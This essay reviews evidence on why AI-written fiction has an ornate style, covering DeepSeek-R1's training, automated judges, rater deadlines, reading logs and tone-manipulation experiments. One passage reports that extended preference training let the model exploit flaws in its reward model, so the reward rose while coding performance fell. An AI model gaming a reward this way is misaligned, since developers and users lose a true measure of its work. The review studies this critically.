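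Alexander isn't sure that the experts' taste should prevail. He argues that if artists gave up every trick that pleases people easily, and then every moderately difficult one, nearly all art would be ugly to nearly everyone. Connoisseurs say they get a higher pleasure in return, but he notes that they spend most of their time criticising each other's art. He adds that his small daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers ever getting from anything. He also likes ornamented buildings and cannot appreciate the modern ones that experts admire.

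Theories that blame untrained readers do not easily explain the novelist Jeanette Winterson's praise for OpenAI's story. She was well qualified to spot superficial tricks and had no quota of comparisons to finish. Two days after Altman's post, the *Guardian* published her *OpenAI's short story is beautiful* (Winterson, 2025), which proposed thinking of AI as "alternative intelligence". Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* reports that Winterson accepted that machines do not feel but thought they could be "taught what feeling feels like", and saw this in the story. Ingram, a journalist, also thought the story was pretty good.

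Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, an essay from a newsletter on fiction, doubts that Winterson loved the story as much as she said, and argues that nobody would have cared about it if a magazine had published it under a human name. The second point is reasonable, since she was partly interested in what a machine's writing could offer human readers. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* quotes her as saying, "AI reads us. Now it's time for us to read AI." But a reader who values a text partly for its origin has a reason other than haste for liking it. She was also judging a single story, so she had no chance to tire of the style.

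### What DeepSeek published about R1's training

Alexander supposes that R1 was a small model and that it probably learned its style from ratings by people with minimal training. DeepSeek's published account contradicts most of this. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the supplement to the company's *Nature* article, gives the underlying model's size as 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. That was large for early 2025, though only 37 billion are active at a time.

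R1 started as a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek trained it first on reasoning and then on about 805,000 example answers, about 178,000 of them for general tasks such as creative writing and role play. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400.

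Those preferences came from a language model. DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had its earlier chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times with the order shuffled. The company kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure the chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall. It then trained a reward model on the results. DeepSeek guarded against two known biases, position and length, but mentions no similar precaution for imagery.

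The judge was instructed to write its own answer first, then to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, and "when needed", creative and novel. Vividness was not among the criteria. Starting from its own answer might well lead the judge to favour responses resembling that answer, which would have moved R1 towards DeepSeek-V3's style.

The stage of R1's training that most resembles RLHF did not involve hurried workers choosing ornate stories over plain ones. People did rewrite some of the model's reasoning in a more conversational style and check outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 had also been through reinforcement learning, so human preferences may have reached R1 indirectly.

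One of the published training examples suggests that R1 was exposed to the style earlier. R1 learned to imitate this example before the preference rewards began. The task is to write a short poem that ends with the words "was tentacles all along". Before writing, the model plans to make the imagery "vivid" and lists useful words such as "waves", "shadows" and "mystery". The poem then opens with shadows that creep beneath the waves. One poem is very little evidence, and shadows are a natural image for a poem about the deep sea, but it shows that developers can teach the habit by example.

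DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because, when it trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This supports the part of nostalgebraist's guess that concerns optimisation, since the model learned to exploit flaws in a measure of preference. However, DeepSeek did not document similar damage to the model's prose.

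### Other explanations for a shared style

R1 and OpenAI's model may have similar styles because R1 learned from text written by other OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text to the base model's training data, but it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the problem is general, because so many companies and researchers use ChatGPT to write, rate and rewrite training text that even models without preference training end up imitating it. If so, the two models are less independent, and their similarity is weaker evidence that raters everywhere reward the same things. This would explain how a style spreads between models, but not how the first model acquired it.

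Another possibility is that automated judges rate eyeball kicks highly. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), in The Star, reports that Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then made increasingly strange versions by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He repeatedly asked the models to rate the versions out of ten for literary quality. They consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated passage, which has an "existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and photons that whisper prayers, uses three of the words that critics had complained about.

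Heilig's experiment makes automated judging a serious alternative to hasty raters as an explanation for R1's fiction, since R1's preference data came from an automated judge, DeepSeek-V3. But he tested OpenAI's later models, and DeepSeek-V3 may have judged differently. The experiment also doesn't show where the judges' preferences came from. If they learned them from human labels, hasty raters could still be the original cause. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved, told the news agency AFP that it wasn't clear to him that human beings are so very different. Experiments that vary particular words can test this directly on people.

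The habits might also come from the human writing that models learn from, where images such as whispering shadows are common. In that case, base models should show the habits as strongly as finished chatbots do. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on chatbots' habit of denying one description to substitute a grander one, cites a large study that compared human and AI texts. The study found that models differ from human writers in grammar and rhetoric, and more so after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The difference persisted in larger models. So something in the later training strengthens these habits, but that training includes imitating examples as well as learning from preferences, and the study covered grammar and rhetoric in general, of which imagery is only a part. For R1, comparing stories from just before and just after the last 400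 training steps would be a much more direct test.

Kriss's explanation, which doesn't involve training methods, is that a model has never tasted or touched anything, so its sensory words have no experience behind them and end up attached to abstractions. Max Read, in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, thinks it just as likely that developers are tuning models to produce an easy effect that impresses people who read superficially. He admits that such explanations are popular because they are satisfying, and that nobody has really tried to build a model that is great at writing. R1's Hemingway pastiche is some evidence against Kriss's explanation, because R1 wrote plainly about the sea without ever having experienced it.

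### Later models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still used this vocabulary. According to Kriss, the Altman story came from an early version of that model. When he asked GPT-5 for a story about a party, it wrote of a "soft hum of distant conversation" and trees that whispered secrets. Its essay about pebbles used "quiet" ten times in 759 words.

Researchers have found related habits in several languages. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) had two people count similes, metaphors and other figures of speech in Persian texts by human writers and six models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the most, with similes in all 100 of its texts. It was released only a few months after R1, so its results are little evidence of progress since then. The researchers had planned to have language models do the counting, but Claude and GPT-4o recognised similes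 and metaphors inconsistently, which is a problem for anyone who uses such models to judge literary prose. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) compared stories by four models with human fiction in English and German. The models wrote more about places as characters perceive them and less about places as settings for action.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026) reports that models with preference or similar training still repeat sensory clichés such as "a shimmer of light" far more often than human writers do, though its experiments were mainly on characters' names. When the researchers banned the overused name Elara, the name Hemlock became more common. They predict, but have not tested, that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer". If they are right, developers who ban the clichés critics cite most often will see other clichés replace them.

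*The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*, a 2026 article in the magazine The Argument, says the list of tics from a year earlier "has held up well" even as AI has advanced. Its examples, such as a girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink", come from prize-listed stories it believes to be AI-written. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, says all the shortlisted writers have personally stated that they used no AI, so the stories can't serve as evidence of how models write.

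Recent AI fiction also shows signs of improvement. Later in 2025, Mills read a scene by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and said that Claude 4 seemed to be the first model to pass the bar of "pretty good". Mills found the writing still overdone, but in a way that looked fixable. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic's first impressions of a competition for AI stories, calls the entries "not slop" but not especially good, and says the same of much human fiction. ChatGPT, by contrast, rated the entries very highly.

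Gwern thought the best entries would be worth rereading after careful editing, and found that their styles varied, from urban horror to martial arts comedy. The repetition was now in the stories' themes, where it was harder to see. Many of the stories could be read as allegories about being an AI, including some that seemed unrelated to the subject, and most of the judges had not noticed this while reading.

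## Reports and timing records of raters at work

The critics who blamed hasty raters for the style of AI fiction had no records of raters at work, but some do exist. Workers have described their deadlines to journalists and a trade union, and researchers have logged how long raters spend on each comparison and which words they read.

### Workers' accounts of their deadlines

In 2023, as Google hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, thousands of contract workers were rating the answers of its chatbot, Bard. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg article, drew on internal documents and interviews with six of these workers. It reported that some deadlines for auditing answers were as short as three minutes.

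Google's guidelines required little checking in that time. Raters had to look out for misleading information, but could rely on what they already knew or a quick web search. The guidelines read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines counted this as a minor mistake. A rater who let it pass was following instructions, so a preference for a fluent but slightly wrong answer is not necessarily a shortcut.

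Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone and presentation instead, and that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the supplier Appen, said an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said its suppliers set the working conditions.

The fullest recent account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the report on 30 September. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

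Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than half of this group, and so at least a third of all respondents, felt that the time was often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week.

The time limits also affect pay. A worker at Telus, another supplier, told the interviewers that a task with a five-minute estimate pays for five minutes even if it takes ten. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, that task pays $1.25, and a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7.50 an hour. On some projects at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, a task that reaches its maximum time expires and pays nothing. A former Outlier worker had to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts in about five minutes. Satisficing theory predicts that raters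 who care about the result will take fewer shortcuts, but these rules lower the hourly pay of raters who take extra time to be careful.

Only 13% of respondents said they were never given tasks outside their training. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised material they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still judge its layout, so this change may give presentation more weight even when raters aren't rushed.

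TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* is good evidence that such limits exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The organisers tested it on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They told people in the introduction that the results would support efforts to build worker power, which probably attracted dissatisfied workers. Respondents also included content moderators, search raters and writers, and the published figures do not give separate results for people who compare AI responses.

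The survey gives only indirect support to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal that strain changes raters' preferences. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. These figures suggest that distressing work is common among data workers, but they don't show whether it changes which response a person chooses.

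Salomons (2026) gives a more recent account in *digital boss*, a personal blog. After leaving a government career, Salomons did online AI training work that included reviewing generated output. Each task had a timer, the software calculated performance from the time taken, and a task that ran over could go to someone else. Salomons, a fast typist who was used to checking work two or three times, had to rush. This is one person's experience at an unnamed company, but it closely resembles what the union's interviewees described a year earlier.

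### Reading time under a deadline

How much a deadline matters depends on the length of the texts. The table assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute and leaves out the time needed to read the prompt or write a reason.

| Length of each answer | Time to read both | Left from three minutes | Left from five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 1 min 15 s | 1 min 45 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 250 words | 2 min 5 s | 55 s | 2 min 55 s |
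| 500 words | 4 min 10 s | None (70 s too short) | 50 s |
| 1,000 words | 8 min 20 s | None | None |

Five minutes is plenty of time to judge two short chatbot answers. With two 500-word answers, it leaves 50 seconds after reading to check facts, compare the answers and choose. A rater with three minutes would read about 720 of the 1,000 words, stopping less than halfway through the second answer.

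The assumed reading speed may be too high. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded people reading pairs of chatbot responses. The readers averaged about 178 to 190 words a minute, although the recording method slowed them down. At that pace, reading two 500-word answers would take more than five minutes.

Neither deadline is known to have applied to comparing stories. The three-minute limit Bloomberg reported was for auditing answers, perhaps one at a time, and the worker who most clearly described a five-minute limit to the union spent all day checking facts. The arithmetic shows how such limits would affect a comparison of long texts, but it is not evidence that companies impose them on fiction.

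### How long raters take without a deadline

Raters can be quick even without a time limit. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) logged 4,200 judgements by 32 professional in-house annotators. The annotators read a conversation and two possible replies, then chose one reply or "neutral". They could pause between batches of ten. They took an average of 56 seconds (median 48) to judge which reply was more harmless and 57 seconds (median 47) to judge which was more helpful.

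These figures exclude any pause longer than 30 seconds. This removes breaks, but it may also remove some reading, since a person can read 120 words in 30 seconds without touching the mouse. The conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset. De Langis and colleagues used the same dataset, and their items averaged 356 words including the prompt, which would take 89 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If He's items were about as long, the annotators either read much faster than that or did not read everything.

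The annotators later watched a replay of their own work and explained their reasons, which took about five minutes per item, far longer than making the judgements. Speech is slow, so this doesn't mean that the original judgement needed five minutes. The annotators may also have thought of some of the reasons only during the replay.

Raters seem to spend more time on the harder parts of the work. When people rated answers about climate change for *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), they generally took longer over accuracy, completeness and similar qualities than over style, clarity and tone, even though they rated presentation first. Part of the difference may come from the form, which required them to identify specific problems whenever they gave a low rating. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that a rater who needs to save time can save most of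 it on accuracy.

Raters also speed up as they go. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), some participants read chatbot responses and others listened to them. Readers' time per response fell by about 16% for each standard deviation in an item's position, which is a little under a third of the session. If the trend was steady, the last responses took little more than half as long as the first. Listeners sped up by only about half as much.

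Either practice or declining effort could explain this. A more suggestive result from the same experiment is that longer responses got higher ratings from both readers and listeners, and the effect was stronger for readers. Readers can see at a glance that a response is long, whereas listeners have to sit through it, so the stronger effect is consistent with readers using visible length as a cue. But the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, and longer responses may also have been better.

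### Where raters stop reading

To find out which parts of a text raters missed, which timing alone can't show, de Langis and colleagues blurred all the text on the screen and made readers uncover it with the mouse. They recruited 300 people through Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness.

The raters often decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end. On average they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. In 54% of comparisons they reread something, most often the response they were about to choose, as if to confirm the decision.

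A response that starts by misunderstanding the question is unlikely to recover, so a rater who has seen enough can sensibly stop reading. But a response could also lose because a weak opening led the rater to stop before reaching text that might have saved it. Voters on public ranking sites may also stop reading early. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's counterpart to Arena, warns that some users may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting, though its team did not measure how many.

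In one example from de Langis and colleagues, a user had asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is that it is "used as a weapon". The rater lingered on this odd claim and then chose the response that contained it. A single case can't show that the phrase was the reason for the choice, but the response had no other obvious appeal.

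The researchers shuffled which response appeared on the left, and the raters showed no preference for either side. A side preference is the habit that satisficing theory predicts most directly.

Skimming did not reduce agreement either. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. (Nobody covers everything by this measure, because readers pass over words such as "the" too quickly for them to be counted.) De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the labels. However, two raters who both stop after an impressive first paragraph are likely to agree, regardless of what they missed at the end.

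Raters who disagreed were slightly slower, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and more often went back and forth between the two responses. A slow vote can therefore indicate a hard choice as well as careful reading, and a quick vote may mean only that one response was obviously worse.

Language models have also had trouble interpreting records of behaviour. He et al. gave models examples of an annotator's past choices and had them predict new ones. For helpfulness, the models were right 50.1% of the time. Adding the log of clicks, scrolling and pauses lowered this to 49.2%, while adding the annotator's spoken reasons raised it to 53.7%. Summaries such as total reading time might have worked better than raw logs, but the researchers did not test them.

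### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

Only one of these studies timed people who were comparing short stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether models trained to reason at length before answering write deeper fiction than related models without that training. The researchers had the models write about 500 words on each of 20 premises, such as a neglected god whose shrine one girl visits every year. This produced 20 pairs of stories by DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and 40 pairs by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 was on a higher reasoning setting in half of the 40.

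The seven readers were undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants. They did not know which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity) and then overall, with no ties allowed. They had a week to judge all 60 pairs and received a flat $100.

The two stories in a pair totalled about 1,070 words, which takes roughly four and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At that speed, the slowest reader had two and a half minutes left for the six choices after reading both stories. The fastest would have had to read nearly 600 words a minute just to finish the stories, with no time left to choose. Payment was flat, so the fastest reader earned about $46 an hour and the slowest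 roughly $14.

The researchers kept the fastest reader's votes. They noted that this reader was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and that removing those votes shifted the results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Removing one of the other readers shifted them by as much as 4.1 points.

This check shows that the fastest reader's overall preference was not unusual, but it can't show that this reader read the stories. Together, the seven readers preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. A reader who tossed a coin for every pair would choose it about 50% of the time. Removing one of seven readers moves the average by one-sixth of the gap between that reader's result and the average of all seven, so removing the coin-tosser would change the result by only 0.9 points.

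#### The readers' choices

| Comparison | Share preferring the first model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard setting) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4% to 77.5% |
| GPT-5 (higher setting) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7% to 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4% to 57.5% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the study does not establish an overall preference for any of the models. These figures come from the November 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The September version used the same votes but reported narrower intervals, and its interval for GPT-5 excluded 50%.

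Readers gave R1's stories 61.4% of the votes for emotional effect, with an interval that just excludes 50%, but 39.3% for engagement. If the critics are right that R1 writes for effect, these readers felt the effect but did not let it decide their overall choice. R1's stories also did not win the comparison despite being longer than V3's in every pair, by 95 words on average.

Agreement between readers was barely above chance. Two readers had the same overall preference 51.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. Across all the questions, agreement averaged 0.07 on a scale similar to kappa. This is evidence against a strong shared bias in this group, because seven people who all favoured the same visible feature would have agreed much more often.

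The researchers attribute the disagreement to taste. Readers seemed to weigh the five qualities differently, and for six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed at least one quality, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. The researchers say that random clicking would not produce such consistency, but a halo effect would, if readers picked a favourite from the opening lines and then gave it credit for empathy and engagement.

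The researchers also cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. But seven people tossing coins would be unanimous about once in 64 pairs, so chance alone would produce about one such pair in 60, and three is only slightly more impressive. The September version was more cautious and listed noise, fatigue and a rating scale too coarse for closely matched stories as other possible causes. In a survey afterwards, three readers reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed the answers, and the other two said "maybe".

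#### Shorter sentences

Of the surface features the researchers measured, sentence length correlated most strongly with readers' preferences. Across the pairs of stories, the correlation between the difference in average sentence length and the share of readers who preferred the reasoning model's story was −0.59, so the reasoning model tended to do better when its sentences were shorter than those in the other story.

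The true link is probably weaker. When readers agree so little, their average vote on a pair is mostly noise. The usual formula for the reliability of an average, with seven readers and an agreement of 0.038 on overall preference, gives

7 × 0.038 / (1 + 6 × 0.038) ≈ 0.22

A measure with a reliability of 0.22 should not correlate with anything much more strongly than about 0.47, the square root of 0.22. The observed correlation of −0.59 is therefore partly due to chance, which is common when researchers single out the strongest of several correlations.

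The link also comes mainly from the GPT pairs, where the correlation was −0.55. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, so its stories may have won because short sentences are easier to read, because these readers like them, or because GPT-5 is better at something else. In the DeepSeek pairs the correlation was −0.25 and not statistically significant, but the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, so this is weak evidence that sentence length stopped mattering. With only 20 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.62 to +0.22.

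Such figures can easily mislead, as the one for total length does. Over all 60 pairs, longer stories did worse, with a correlation of −0.34, but within each of the GPT and DeepSeek sets they did slightly better, though not significantly. The overall correlation is negative because GPT-5 wrote shorter stories than its rival and tended to win, while R1 wrote longer ones and tended to lose.

Replacing hurried raters with an automated judge does not remove surface-feature bias. In the same study, an automated judge's scores followed surface features more closely than the human raters' scores did. The researchers built the judge from several language models and tuned it to match human ratings of older stories. It preferred the reasoning model, R1, in 59 of the 60 pairs, and its engagement scores had a correlation of −0.70 with sentence length. Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, since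 the judge also chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs where sentence length hardly differed.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies shows that haste makes raters rely more on style. The workers' accounts show that some raters are short of time, but not how this changes their choices. The logs include both times and choices, but each rater decided how long to take, and the difficulty of a pair affects both the time taken and the choice. The psychological depth study recorded the time each reader spent on each pair, but its analysis treats reading time and sentence length separately and does not test whether sentence length mattered more in quick judgements.

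In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged literary style with or without a label attributing the text to a human or an AI. They took significantly longer without a label. An easy cue apparently sped up their judgement, but this does not show that time pressure makes people rely on such cues.

Researchers could test that directly by randomly assigning raters short or long time limits and showing them texts that differ in one surface feature, such as headings. If raters chose the texts with headings less often under the longer limit, haste would explain some of the headings' appeal. A search of research preprints found no experiment of this kind, though one may exist elsewhere.

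An experiment comparing short and long time limits would not need to be large. Suppose raters preferred the response with headings in 60% of comparisons under a short limit and 54% under a long one. About 1,060 independent comparisons in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 2,120, would be smaller than the 3,000 judgements that de Langis and colleagues collected.

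## Experiments that change the style of a text and ask raters to judge it

When raters choose the more confident of two answers, that answer may also be better in other ways. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers can make two versions of an answer that differ only in tone and compare their ratings. Any difference in the ratings is then due to tone or chance.

Changing a text's style and asking raters to judge it is the strongest test of surface-feature bias, because it rules out the confounders that affect any study of unaltered texts. But it is hard to change a text's style without changing anything else.

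### Unintended changes

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked through this problem for reward models, and the same logic applies to people. If R is the score that a text receives, the effect of a feature is

effect = average of [R(text with the feature) − R(same text without it)]

Existing texts rarely come in such pairs, so someone has to write the missing version. Researchers often use a language model for this, and it may change more than they ask.

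To show that a rewrite can change more than the intended feature, Reber and colleagues used a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, so a simple comparison made an initial vowel appear to lower scores. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it lost its initial vowel, but GPT-4o had also corrected its typos without being asked.

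They solved this by rewriting the review again so that it began with a vowel. The score stayed at −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the correct effect, because GPT-4o had cleaned up both. The method works if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whether or not the text has the feature. The first condition could easily fail when the feature is confidence, since a model may add claims when it makes an answer more assertive and remove them when it makes an answer more cautious.

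Even an experiment that changes only the style of a text can't distinguish a shortcut from a taste unless the question put to raters has a right answer. A rater may simply like a confident tone, but overlooking a false statement because it sounds confident is a mistake.

### Factual errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether answers contained factual errors. They used five models that are now very old, including Llama 2, to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be assertive and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The other answers had no such instruction.

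The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another gave overall scores and a third rated the tone. The researchers also marked errors in 300 of the answers for each type of error, to check whether the instructions had changed the actual number of errors. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
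|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found twice as many errors in the assertive answers. The researchers' error rate was about eleven times the crowdworkers' rate for assertive answers and less than twice their rate for cautious ones.

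Part of the gap arises because Hosking and colleagues used the crowdworkers' most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one rater in four noticed did not count. This lowers the crowdworkers' figures for every tone, so it can't by itself explain why the order reversed.

The researchers' own figures are less precise. The 300 answers were spread over five kinds of instruction, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is roughly 14 answers and 12.5% is about six. By a rough calculation, the gaps for assertive and cautious answers differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance. But the gaps for assertive answers and those with no special instruction differ by only about 0.8 standard errors. The experiment's evidence that raters treat confident and cautious answers differently is therefore stronger than its evidence that confidence hides errors. Caution may instead prompt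 raters to look for errors.

The overall scores show a similar pattern. Cautious answers scored lowest, while assertive and complex ones scored only slightly higher than answers written without special instructions.

#### Attentive raters who missed errors

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the team's first experiment, crowdworkers who met the same requirements caught more than 97% of the mismatched answers included as an attention check. Raters can therefore pay attention and still be biased. But a mismatched answer, such as a product description in reply to a question about gin, is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

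The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence per pair of answers checked for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read the prompt and both answers and consider seven types of error. They may have read everything but looked up only the claims that seemed doubtful, which would make tone a shortcut for deciding what to check.

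Raters also seemed to miss repetition, which they could have spotted without looking anything up. The researchers found it in 10.5% of assertive answers, and the crowdworkers in 1.2%. With no special instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. The researchers' percentages represent only about six assertive answers and three with no special instruction, so they are weak evidence that a confident tone does more than discourage fact-checking.

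#### Changes in content

The hidden instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as their style. When a model called Command received the cautious instruction and a question about how to make sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. With the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin.

Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Many were refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers under the cautious instruction. With refusals excluded, the remaining cautious answers may have been about easier subjects. The errors in assertive answers may also have been more technical and harder to notice regardless of tone.

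The researchers had a hypothesis about the result when they judged the errors, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is weaker evidence than the error rates, because raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive. Separate groups rated tone and quality, so a halo effect within one rater's scores can't explain the correlation, but the wording of the question might. Complexity, which the form defined more neutrally, had a correlation of 0.53 with quality.

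### Swapping the words that express certainty

Researchers can vary how confident a text sounds without changing its argument by altering only words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this with explanations written by AI. Each explanation was randomly given hedged, neutral or confident wording, regardless of whether it contained an error, and the researchers checked that the changes did not affect its length.

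*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests how strongly people respond to hedges. Participants worked with an AI and decided whether to accept its statements. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the 36 statements that were wrong, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%.

The researchers then placed hedges according to the AI's uncertainty, which put them on 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points on the hedged errors and by 18.4 points on correct statements overall, though neither drop was statistically significant. If these drops are real, people responded to the hedges but could not tell which ones deserved attention. In the lens model, relying on hedges is sensible only if they tend to appear on wrong statements. Participants were deciding whether to believe a partner, so the size of the effect may not carry over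 to ratings of writing.

Researchers have used similar edits to test automated judges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used a dictionary of hedges to add hedging to confident rewrites of 504 scientific papers, which lowered their review scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presented the same scientific ideas to AI judges in different styles. Having human raters judge the same texts would show whether people and models have the same bias.

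### Deliberately flawed answers

Another approach is to add flaws to answers and see how much each one lowers an answer's rating. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

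Factual errors take effort to find, while anyone can see that an answer is short or ungrammatical, so this result is what we would expect if raters took shortcuts. But the comparison depends on how serious each flaw was. A very short answer may leave out most of what the user needs, and a reader could reasonably prefer a full answer with one wrong date. Grammatical mistakes make a better comparison because they often leave the meaning intact, but there is still no common scale for comparing their severity with that of factual errors.

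Wu and Aji also had judges score several qualities separately, including accuracy, instead of giving one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' judgements, particularly of factual accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'.

Asking raters to score accuracy separately makes them consider it but doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it. A rater who doesn't know that a date is wrong will give the answer full marks for accuracy on any rating form. A halo effect may also distort the accuracy score.

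Giving raters a list of errors to check can change what they give weight to. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores were more closely related to specific errors among people who had checked for those errors than among other people. A list may therefore help most with problems that raters can recognise but would otherwise overlook.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) altered answers to test whether judges overlook misinformation and whether an appearance of authority or an attractive presentation sways them. Both people and language models were vulnerable, to varying degrees.

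### "Delve" and other overused words

The best-known stylistic feature of early chatbots was their use of words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". In PubMed's biomedical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spread in this way and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. Some people suspected that the words came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where such words might be more common. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English.

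Another possibility was that hurried raters everywhere took such words as a sign of quality. To test this, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of scientific abstracts. They told it to use words from a list of four in one version and to avoid all the suspect words in the other. They recruited 201 people in India, each of whom saw five of these pairs among other items. After they removed careless and unrealistically fast participants, 607 ratings remained.

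Raters slightly preferred the versions without the overused words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). Abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence did worst. Raters chose against them about 58% of the time, which was significantly different from the results for control pairs. For the other abstracts, raters favoured the versions with the overused words by less than two percentage points.

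Juzek and Ward suspected that participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also thought that forcing words into an abstract had made it worse. For example, adding "surpasses" to an abstract will probably make it strained or wrong if the paper doesn't say that one thing is better than another. Raters may have disliked these faults rather than the words themselves.

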